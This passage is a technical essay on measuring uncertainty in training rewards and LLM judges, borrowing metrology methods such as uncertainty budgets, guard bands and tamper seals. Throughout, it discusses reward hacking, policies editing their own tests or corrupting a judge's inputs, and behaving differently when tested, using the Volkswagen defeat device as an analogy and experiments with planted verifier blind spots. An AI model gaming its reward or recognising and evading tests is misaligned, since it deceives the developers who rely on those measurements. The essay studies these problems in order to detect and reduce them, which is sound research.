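STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from a 2023 paper by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances built in a similar way. The calculation first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then scales both rewards to a common size and measures the distance between them. Unlike EPIC, it accounts for how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true goal.

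That guarantee is valuable if one of the two rewards is the goal, as in a simulation where researchers wrote the true reward. In practice, the second reward is usually another proxy. Suppose each of two proxies is the sum of the true value, an error shared by both proxies, and independent noise. The true value and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. No bonuses are involved, so only the correlations matter.

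| Comparison | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 and proxy 2 | 2/2.04 = 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Either proxy and the true value | 1/√2.04 = 0.70 | 0.39 |

The proxies are almost four times as close to each other as to the measurand. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so

D(proxy 1, true) ≤ D(proxy 1, proxy 2) + D(proxy 2, true).

As in a traceability chain, a short distance to proxy 2 is reassuring only if somebody has already established that proxy 2 is close to the true reward.

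### Healthy curves and corrupted training

During training, developers usually watch graphs of the loss and the average reward. Bajaj calls it "evaluation blindness" when a system is failing but every measurement in use looks as it would in a working system, and no other signal reveals the problem. In reward hacking, for example, the average reward rises as expected while quality falls, and the human evaluation that could show the decline isn't part of the training run.

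The most concrete case in the paper is a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. When a policy learns from text that an earlier version of it wrote, the algorithm can correct for the mismatch by weighting each token (a word or piece of a word) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In part of the KL penalty calculation, the code used the average ratio for the whole answer instead of each token's own. In a two-token answer with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, both tokens would get a weight of 1 and the correction would have no effect.

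The loss still fell and the policy appeared to improve. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3. The error was in how the algorithm used the numbers, so the reward itself could have been perfect.

Bajaj distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where none of the available signals could reveal the failure. Bajaj classes the TRL bug as structural because detecting it required an outside specification. The distinction is somewhat blurry, since a developer could have calculated the right weights by hand for a three-token answer and run that as a routine test. But such a test also supplies a reference value, which the training graphs lack.

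The paper reports that 53% of 36 publicly documented failures were silent. These failures occurred in deployed systems, so the figure doesn't indicate how often training goes wrong unnoticed. One of its examples is the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors examined the accounts but treated the system's output as the truth.

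### When somebody wants a false reading

An obvious objection to borrowing from metrology is that training favours whatever raises the reading, whereas measuring a steel rod gives the rod no incentive to appear longer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the assumption behind ordinary science as "nature is honest", and contrasts this with business, politics and warfare, where agents may try to mislead each other.

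Metrologists have long dealt with dishonest shopkeepers. Legal metrology covers measurements that the law regulates, such as those made by petrol pumps and electricity meters. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) advises the people who write rules for such instruments to consider the value of the goods, whether the device stands unattended, whether anyone can check the measurement later, and the "motivation of the defrauder". Higher risks call for stronger protection and closer examination of the software.

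Many safeguards are meant to make interference either impossible or evident. For example, an instrument can have a counter that cannot be reset and goes up by one whenever somebody changes a protected setting. The manufacturer permanently marks the counter's starting value on the case. An inspector who finds a different value on the display treats it as a broken seal.

OIML also covers instruments that contain a neural network whose weights change during use. In its example, the software calculates a hash, a short code that in practice identifies one exact set of weights. The software logs a new hash after every change, and the owner keeps the matching weights for as long as national law requires. Some of these measures are easy to apply in training.

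| Measure for instruments | Possible counterpart for a reward | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Seal or non-resettable counter | Test files that the policy cannot edit, with a checksum before each grading | Weak tests that the policy can pass without editing |
| Interface that accepts only permitted commands | A grader that receives the answer and nothing else from the policy | Text in the answer that misleads the judge |
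| Log of each changed setting, with old and new values | Log of every change to the judge, rubric and weights | Errors that were there from the start |
| Hash of the network's weights | Hash of the reward model stored with each score | Whether the model measures the right thing |

OIML's requirement that no hidden or undocumented functions exist seems out of reach for a learned judge, because nobody can list everything the judge responds to. A phrase that reliably adds two points is in effect an undocumented function.

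The last column shows how far legal metrology answers the objection. Legal metrology protects the instrument well against interference, such as an agent editing its own tests. But a seal would not have stopped the robot that hovered in front of the object, because the robot never touched the camera or its software.

### The car that recognised the test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is closer to that second problem. According to the US government's account, as reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the company sold diesel cars with software that detected whether the car was driving on the road or undergoing a standard test on a dynamometer (a set of rollers). The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

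The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought a civil case. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the main figures:

- about 590,000 cars of model years 2009 to 2016
- emissions of nitrogen oxides up to 40 times the standard for cars with 2.0-litre engines, and up to nine times for those with 3.0-litre engines
- a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, after the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts
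- a further $1.5 billion in separate civil settlements.

The Volkswagen Jetta diesel was certified to a limit of 0.07 grams per mile, according to EPA. Forty times that limit is 2.8 grams, more than double the 1.25 grams an older standard allowed diesel cars from the mid-1990s. EPA cautions that differences in the rules make such comparisons difficult.

This could work even if the testers' instruments were accurate. They measured emissions on the rollers, while the regulators cared about emissions in normal driving, and the software made the two differ. In the terms of medical laboratories, a car on rollers was no longer commutable with a car on the road.

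More tests on the same rollers would have given the same reassuring result. The discrepancy came to light because researchers at West Virginia University compared test emissions with real-world emissions (Los Angeles Times, 2017). In September 2015, EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. The equivalent for a reward would be to grade some of the policy's work with a method not used in training, under conditions the policy cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

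The comparison has limits. People at Volkswagen designed the deception, so investigators could look for motives, documents and witnesses, but a policy can learn to behave differently under test without anybody intending it. A car model also reaches the regulator more or less finished, whereas a policy in training may get feedback on millions of attempts. Large fines give companies a reason not to cheat, but penalties can also teach a policy to hide its violations, as Baum's analysis shows. Metrologists know how to deal with an object that isn't passive, but they have less experience with one that adapts this quickly.

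In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that changes its reward function from one that corrupts the information the function receives. Seals mainly guard against the first, while the hovering gripper is closer to the second. Inspectors assume a motive to cheat and make cheating difficult or visible, whereas Everitt and colleagues look for ways to design an agent that gains nothing from tampering. For example, an agent could use its present reward function to evaluate all its plans, including a plan to replace that function with a more generous one, so that the replacement would bring no benefit. But this protects the present reward function along with any mistake the designer made in writing it.

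## A trial uncertainty budget for a language-model reward

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a GUM-style uncertainty budget for a training reward, though a company could have an unpublished one. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people have only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk assessment.

Some reward models output an uncertainty. The one in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. This distribution describes the overall uncertainty but doesn't break it down by source.

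The closest thing to a budget comes from researchers who use judge models to compare finished systems. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job of assessing a model's output, but that researchers mostly study them separately. Methods for one should therefore be useful for the other, with some adjustments.

### Itemising the variance of a benchmark

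These researchers borrow from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. The theory treats a pupil's essay mark as one of many the pupil could have received from other raters, on other topics or on other days. Researchers have several raters mark the same essays to estimate how much variance comes from each source. They then use those estimates to predict how precise a different design would be, such as one with twice as many raters.

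Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this to language models under the name "total evaluation error". Without its terms for temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the model is

score = average + item + wording + judge + (item × wording) + (item × judge) + (wording × judge) + noise.

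An item is a prompt together with one system's answer to it, and a wording is one phrasing of the judge's instructions. The item-by-judge interaction covers cases where a judge scores an answer lower than its usual severity would predict. Statisticians call the full model a mixed model because it treats items and wordings as random samples from larger populations, but judges as deliberate choices.

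To get the variance of the benchmark's average score, Messing divides each component by the number of things the average covers:

Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + …,

where N is the number of items and M the number of judges. The usual error bar, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N, leaves out the judge term. Suppose scores vary by 1 point between items and by 0.5 between judges. With 100 items and one judge, the usual standard error is 0.10, but the full one is √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51. With 10,000 items, the usual figure falls to 0.01 and the full one is still 0.50.

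Messing tried the method on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded the work. Three judges graded 141 items. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score and the item-by-judge term for another 16.7%, while the wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%. On this benchmark and a political labelling task, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the full ones were roughly two to three times as large.

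*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found that judges mattered even more. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and the same five graded all the answers from 1 to 10. With one judge and one answer per question, differences in the judges' average severity made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. Three different models came first, depending on the judge.

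The proposed remedy is to rotate the judges so that each grades equally often and their differences in severity cancel out. With five judge calls per question, using a single judge produced a different winner than the full panel in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20%.

Judges can disagree even when the task looks mechanical. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven providers score 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions. The thirteen measures included sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores lay between transcripts, 33.4% between providers, and 32.2% in particular combinations of provider and transcript. For one measure, the models counted specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divided by the length of the text. Only 4% of the variance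 in that measure lay between transcripts.

### What cancels in training

A benchmark score is an average over many items, whereas training usually compares individual answers to the same prompt. This changes which errors matter.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work through the case of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score is above the group's average. If answer j has true quality Qⱼ and its score has error ξⱼ, training uses

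(Qⱼ − Q̄) + (ξⱼ − ξ̄),

where a bar means the average over the group. A judge that marks everything one point too low makes every ξ equal to −1, so the second bracket is zero.

For a single judge, the score can be broken down as

score = quality + judge offset + answer-by-judge term + repeat noise.

When the judge grades two answers A and B to the same prompt, the difference is

score_A − score_B = (Q_A − Q_B) + (t_A − t_B) + (e_A − e_B),

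where t is the answer-by-judge term and e is the repeat noise. The offset has gone, and with it the component that dominated Zhu and colleagues' benchmark scores. But suppose the judge overrates bulleted lists and only answer A has one. Then t_A is larger than t_B, and A gains the same advantage however often the judge repeats the comparison.

Generalizability theory makes a similar distinction between relative decisions, which only need a ranking, and absolute decisions, which need the scores themselves. In the study of earnings calls, the provider's own share drops out of a ranking. For one provider, the share of variance that reflects the transcripts then rises from 34% to 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2) = 52%. Averaging all seven providers gives

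34.4/(34.4 + 32.2/7) = 88% for rankings, and 34.4/(34.4 + 65.6/7) = 79% for score levels.

These figures use the average shares. Boustanifar and Mansouri also looked at the thirteen measures individually and found that the seven-provider average reached a conventional 80% threshold on ten of them for rankings, but on only five for score levels.

A judge's offset cancels only if that judge grades every answer in the group. A developer can rotate judges from prompt to prompt, but rotating them within a group would reintroduce the offsets.

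### The budget

The figures below are invented, for one judge that scores answers on a 10-point scale.

| Source | One answer | Difference between two answers | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge offset | 0.7 | 0 | Several judges grade the same answers; compare their averages |
| Answer-by-judge | 0.6 | 0.85 | Same data; look at what remains after removing the averages |
| Answer-by-wording | 0.3 | 0.42 | The judge grades the same answers under several versions of its instructions |
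| Repeat noise | 0.4 | 0.57 | The judge grades the same answer many times |
| Combined | 1.05 | 1.10 | Root of the sum of squares |

All four are Type A evaluations. For the difference, each line except the offset is √2 times its value for one answer, because both answers contribute an independent error:

√[2 × (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.4²)] = √1.22 = 1.10 points.

Suppose the judge gives A a 7 and B a 6. A's one-point lead is slightly smaller than its standard uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed and we have no other information about the answers, B has about an 18% chance of actually being better.

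The obvious remedy is to run the judge several times and average. Eight repeats cut the variance of the repeat noise from 0.16 to 0.02, but leave the other lines alone:

√[2 × (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.02)] = 0.97 points.

Calling three different judges once each lowers the uncertainty further, to 0.73 points, because it also divides the answer-by-judge variance by three. This assumes that the judges' preferences are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.88 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale. Three models from one company therefore probably reduce the uncertainty less than three independent judges would.

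Rotating judges within the group would be a mistake here, because the two offsets would add 2 × 0.7² to the variance of the difference and raise its standard uncertainty from 1.10 to 1.48 points.

Zheng and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to GRPO. If the errors are independent and normal, the probability that training pushes an answer in the right direction is

Φ( s / (u√(1 − 1/G)) ),

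for an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average. Here s is that standard deviation, u is the standard uncertainty of one score without the offset, G is the number of answers in the group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a group of eight answers has s = 0.5. With the budget's u of 0.78, training gets the direction right 75% of the time. Eight repeats raise this to 78%, and three independent judges to 85%.

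Even this overstates the importance of repeat noise, which averages out over many updates, unlike the judge's fixed preferences.

### Are the figures plausible?

The trial budget's figures may be somewhat optimistic. In Zhu and colleagues' data, removing the judges' offsets and the differences between questions and answers left a variance of 0.56 to 1.49, depending on which model's answers the judges scored. That is a standard deviation of 0.75 to 1.22 points, which includes repeat noise and every interaction. The corresponding figure in the trial budget is 0.78, near the bottom of that range.

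The budget also lacks a line for the wording of the answer. Zheng and colleagues rewrote each of 60 travel plans in 55 ways that kept the content, for instance by changing the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Three judges scored every version from 1 to 10. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance across rewrites averaged between 0.59 and 1.28, depending on the number of travellers. When the judges scored the same text repeatedly, the variance was only 0.22 to 0.62.

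One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, returned identical scores for identical text, but its variance across rewrites reached 1.72, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. An uncertainty estimate based only on repeated calls would have been zero for this judge.

Cached replies can also make repeats misleading. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges stored earlier replies, and 99.8% of the sets of repeats initially came back as exact copies. The repeat noise therefore appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the duplicated response identifiers.

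A developer could try to shrink the largest line in the budget by asking the judge which of two answers is better instead of asking for two scores. In Anand's data, this nearly removed the judges' individual preferences between systems. It also made answer order an influence quantity, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders should cancel most of this effect. But Anand measured preferences between whole systems, and judges who agree about which system is better overall might still disagree about two answers from the same policy.

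### Lines that are harder to fill

The table covers only what a developer can find by varying the judge, its instructions and the number of calls. A full budget would need at least three more lines.

**Ambiguity of the measurand.** A developer can estimate some of this ambiguity by asking several informed people to each write down what "helpful" means for a kind of question, then having the same careful graders apply every version to the same answers. Suppose the grades for an answer vary by 0.5 points from one version to another.

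**Reference error** matters if the developer uses expert grades to correct the judge. If experts' grades for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average of three has a standard uncertainty of 0.7/√3 = 0.4. An error that all the experts share does not show up in this scatter, so it would need a separate Type B estimate. Any disagreement among the experts about what "helpful" means should be counted only on the line for ambiguity.

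If these two are independent of the rest and of each other, the uncertainty of the difference becomes

√[2 × (0.61 + 0.25 + 0.16)] = 1.43 points.

**Change of output distribution.** This line covers answers that the policy has not yet learned to write, so no measurement made before training can fill it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, writes true utility as the learned reward plus an error, and lists how this error spreads through optimisation among the field's most important open problems. Grading fresh answers gives a Type A estimate for the current checkpoint only, and extending it to the next one requires a judgement about how fast the policy is changing.

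If the developer rents the judge model, the uncertainty budget also needs a line for drift. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, found that all five model version changes it tested altered the judge's severity, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. If one version grades the whole group of answers, a change in severity alone cancels out, but a change in which answers the judge overrates does not.

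Some influences may also remain unidentified. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, calls the extra uncertainty they cause "dark uncertainty". People often discover such an influence through a correlation that shows that it exists but not what it is. For example, if a judge's errors were larger for prompts from one supplier, a developer could add a line for the supplier to the budget before knowing why they are larger.

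Even a complete total would not predict how badly training will go. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some reward errors are harmless to training and some even help it. The usual accuracy tests for reward models treat every wrong ranking as equally bad. Weighting wrong rankings by their likely harm usually predicted the trained language models' performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

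### Correcting a judge with labelled answers

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's 1978 method for medical screening tests is a standard way to correct a known bias in a judge that passes or fails answers.

Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's overall pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

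and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A developer estimates q₁ and q₀ from a sample of human-labelled answers. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers, fails 80% of bad ones, and passes 55% of answers overall. The corrected share of good answers is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 50%.

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the pass rate. An error of 2 percentage points becomes about 3 points in the result when J = 0.7, and 10 points when J = 0.2.

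Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from the overall pass rate. If the judge passed 5 percentage points more of the labelled answers than people did, the corrected figure would again be 50%. The paper proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Its analysis assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest.

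Training breaks that assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when someone calibrates a judge on one model's answers and reuses the result for another's. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the case study, reusing a calibration could reverse a comparison, so that the better model appeared worse with high confidence.

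A policy before and after training is in effect two models. Suppose the policy in the example doesn't improve but learns to fool the judge, which now rejects only 50% of bad answers instead of 80%. The raw pass rate rises from 55% to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. With the old calibration, the corrected rate rises from 50% to (0.70 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 71%, so the correction increases the false gain from 15 percentage points to 21.

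The correction also applies only to an average, not to any particular answer. Before the policy changed, an answer that passed was good with probability 0.45/0.55 = 82%, and one that failed was good with probability 11%. A developer could use 0.82 and 0.11 as the rewards instead of 1 and 0, but the ranking of answers would be the same. GRPO commonly divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and the update would then be identical too. A labelled sample is therefore more useful for checking how training is going than for repairing the reward.

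### Extending the GUM to learned models

Metrologists have begun to write rules for instruments that include a trained model. In *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025) divide the uncertainty of such an instrument into a part from the physical inputs, as in any budget, and a part from the learned model, which only approximates the true relationship. The GUM's usual procedure assumes that the second part is negligible.

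They tested the idea on a circuit for measuring resistance, where a known equation gives the right answer. They trained a neural network on 5,000 simulated examples and then calibrated it at 50 known resistances, with 30 different sets of inputs at each. At many of the 50 points, the network's uncertainty was too high for their purpose because it was close to their 1% target. A new network trained on 490,000 examples met the requirement. When they measured a real resistor of about 1,100 ohms, only the new network's result was compatible with the equation's.

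Their other example, the output of a power plant, has no practical equation. The first network's bias in this example was considerably larger near the ends of the range than in the middle. The same pattern would be worrying in a reward model, because training pushes answers towards the top of the reward scale.

More data won't always make the model's part of the uncertainty negligible. When it doesn't, *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* (Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nested Monte Carlo calculation. It draws many possible model errors for each output of an ordinary Monte Carlo run, then pools the results into a single distribution that includes both parts.

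A reward model's input is a text that the developer knows exactly, so physical inputs contribute hardly any uncertainty. Almost all the uncertainty is in the part of the budget that users of the GUM can normally ignore.

Pass/fail rewards need a different extension because "pass" is not a quantity. In the vocabulary's terms, pass/fail status is a nominal property, like blood group. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that neither the vocabulary nor the GUM covers uncertainty for nominal properties. The GUM series does cover how to decide whether a product conforms to a limit, but it assumes a fixed decision rule, with no training phase that could add uncertainty.

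Bilson and colleagues propose reporting a probability for each class, in place of the distribution that a measured quantity would have. In the example above, "pass" would become "good with probability 0.82, bad with probability 0.18". They list five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data, the choice of model, its fitted parameters, errors in new inputs, and cases where the same observation could come from more than one class. The last also applies to unit tests, since a correct program and a faulty one can produce identical results.

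### Reliability and validity

Most of these methods estimate reliability, which is how far scores would stay the same under another judge, another wording or another run, rather than validity, which is whether the scores track what the designer wants. If three programs each scored an answer by counting its words, their scores would match exactly, whatever the wording of the grading instructions, and would be the same on every run. Every line of the trial table would then be zero, even though word count is a poor measure of helpfulness.

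Messing states that total evaluation error concerns reliability. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly criticizes published safety scores because their stated variance reflects only the test's internal instability. Without calibration against outcomes in real use, such scores fail to track harm.

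Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, show how much reliability and validity can differ in practice. They adapted a method that factories use to separate variation in parts from variation in gauges, and applied it to panels of judge models. On 17,325 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the majority vote of up to 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. Some of those errors may be quirks of individual voters, since people also disagree about answers. Ba and colleagues also built a risk score that needs no labels, based on the judges' uncertainty, disagreements and sensitivity to changes such as swapping the order of the answers. In the half of the test cases with the lowest risk scores, the panel was still wrong 19.5% of the time.

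Labelled samples can provide evidence of validity only to the extent that the labels are valid. If the people who label answers also favour long ones, the Rogan-Gladen formula will correct the judge towards that preference.

### A distance reward for comparison

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that metrology may suit physical signals from hardware, while measurements of AI behaviour may have more in common with psychological testing. To see the difference, suppose a robot arm receives more reward the closer its gripper is to a block. A camera locates the block, and the arm's joint angles give the gripper's position. The figures are again invented.

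| Source | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of camera and arm | 1.5 mm | 1 | 1.5 mm |
| Camera's depth reading | 1.0 mm | 1 | 1.0 mm |
| Delay between camera and arm | 5 ms | Gripper speed, 200 mm/s | 1.0 mm |
| Joint angle | 0.02° | 10.5 mm per degree at a reach of 600 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Arm temperature | 5 K | 0.014 mm per K for aluminium | 0.07 mm |

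The combined standard uncertainty is about 2.1 mm. Every sensitivity coefficient comes from geometry or physics, whereas the trial budget for the judge has no such coefficients. Its entries record only observed scatter, and no equation explains why one answer gains half a point and another loses it.

The robot's budget covers only distance. A gripper that hovers next to the block without picking it up would get an accurate reward for the wrong thing, so physical models don't solve the problem of validity.

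They do help when the policy changes. If training teaches the arm to move at 400 mm/s, the contribution from the delay doubles to 2.0 mm and the total rises to 2.7 mm. The designer can calculate this before the arm ever moves that fast, whereas with a judge model the developer has to wait for the new answers and grade them.

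## Using stated uncertainty during training

A developer who had an uncertainty for each reward could use it during training to raise the passing score, reduce the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain, stop training early or correct the reward itself. Researchers have tried versions of all of these, mostly without first drawing up an uncertainty budget.

### Moving the pass mark

For products that must meet a specification, JCGM distinguishes a tolerance limit on the true value from an acceptance limit on the measured value. The gap between them is a guard band. Suppose a bag of flour must hold at least 1,000 grams and the scale has a standard uncertainty of 2 grams. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, the packer accepts a bag only if the scale reads 1,004 grams or more. If the errors are normally distributed and the packer knows nothing else about the bag, a bag measured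 at exactly 1,004 grams has a 2.3% chance of being underweight, and the chance is smaller for higher readings.

Guard bands cause some good products to be rejected. In an example from JCGM, a machine makes 1,500-ohm resistors, 90% of which are within the tolerance of 0.2 ohms. The factory tests them with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms, and narrows the acceptance limits by 0.02 ohms on each side. Out of 100 resistors, it ships 84, only one of which is faulty, but rejects 7 good ones.

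A guard band can be placed outside the limit instead if wrong rejections are the worse mistake. In another of JCGM's examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a 100 km/h limit. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they should ignore readings below about 107 km/h.

A single score from the judge in the trial budget has a standard uncertainty of 1.05 points. If only answers that deserve at least a 7 should pass, a guard band of two standard uncertainties raises the pass mark to 9.1 out of 10. The judge would then fail about 85% of the answers that deserve an 8.

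JCGM assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic effect it recognises. The technician who forgot to correct the steel rod for temperature made an error of 34.5 micrometres, which is far too large for a guard band of 4.2 micrometres to cover. JCGM also points out that the risk depends on the production process, because a tester has few chances to be wrong when the process rarely makes borderline items. In training, the policy is the production process, so every update to the policy can change the risk.

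### Two verifiers with the same error rate

Suppose 5% of a policy's attempts are correct, and a verifier passes 95% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 47.5 of the 50 correct ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

19 / (19 + 47.5) = 29%.

The effect on training depends on which wrong attempts pass. The verifier might give every wrong attempt a 2% chance of passing, or it might always pass one kind of wrong answer that makes up 2% of the wrong attempts. In a crude model of training, each update multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

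| Updates | Wrong share of rewards: random mistakes | Wrong share of rewards: blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 30% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 53% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 99% |

When a verifier makes random mistakes, correct attempts pass far more often than wrong ones and soon replace them. A verifier with a blind spot passes one particular wrong answer every time but correct answers only 95% of the time, so the frequency of that wrong answer relative to a correct one grows by about 5% at each update. A developer who only counted errors before training could not tell these two verifiers apart.

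Running the verifier twice would separate random mistakes from the blind spot. If the developer requires an attempt to pass both times, which works like a guard band, random mistakes make up 0.8% of the rewards instead of 29%, but the verifier rejects about 10% of correct attempts instead of 5%. The second run doesn't catch wrong attempts that fall in the blind spot, because they pass both times.

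Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the theory for random mistakes. What matters is Youden's J, which is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 here. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong attempts changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong attempts die out, and noise only delays this. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative the wrong attempts take over. On this account it is no disaster that 29% of the early rewards are wrong.

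The claim that noise only slows training is disputed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it on grade-school maths problems with two small models. Noise in the verifier left an accuracy gap that substantially more computing power did not close.

### Training with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random mistakes with blind spots in a verifier. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always check the answer, and planted errors in the verifier. They trained two models for 500 steps each, with 256 attempts per step. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the sums.

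| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

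A verifier that passed half of all wrong answers at random did much less harm than one that passed wrong answers only when they were near misses. The second verifier's pass rate for wrong answers rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every attempt earned the reward, so the model could learn very little from comparisons between attempts.

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different kinds of answer. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, while those that learned to write "python" produced something like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measured the difference by averaging the true advantage (how much better an attempt is than others at the same problem) over all attempts containing a given phrase. Rewarding a common phrase with a negative average led to collapse,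 while rewarding one with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear on their own.

The effect also depended on the model. An instruction-trained version of Qwen never wrote "python", so that blind spot did it no harm. A smaller blind spot could also do more harm than a larger one. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, its initial error rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. The errors were artificial and the task was simple, though the pattern held for a model with 32 billion parameters.

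Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic, but they mainly studied random mistakes. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. In GRPO, this reverses the sign of each answer's advantage A. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A,

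so with p = 20% the training signal still points the right way at 60% of its usual strength. Late in training, the average score was within about a point of the 89.0 reached without noise. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing results for individual answers did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 at a rate of only 10%.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer could pass reliably. They also tried language models as verifiers, with one run each. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

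Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. In one case they describe, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but did little harm, since accuracy on new problems hardly changed and wrong passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Another verifier's pass rate for wrong answers rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. This result compared different models rather than stages of one training run, so it only suggests what training might do.

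### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the pass rates for correct and wrong attempts can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to each reward, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. In the example, a pass becomes 1.054 and a fail becomes −0.022. The average reward is then exactly 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* first estimates how often rewards flip, then adjusts the training signal so that it is correct on average. Researchers apply this correction later in the calculation because GRPO's rescaling would otherwise cancel it. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for a similar correction with real verifiers, and up to 6.7 points for reward models whose error rates came from a labelled sample.

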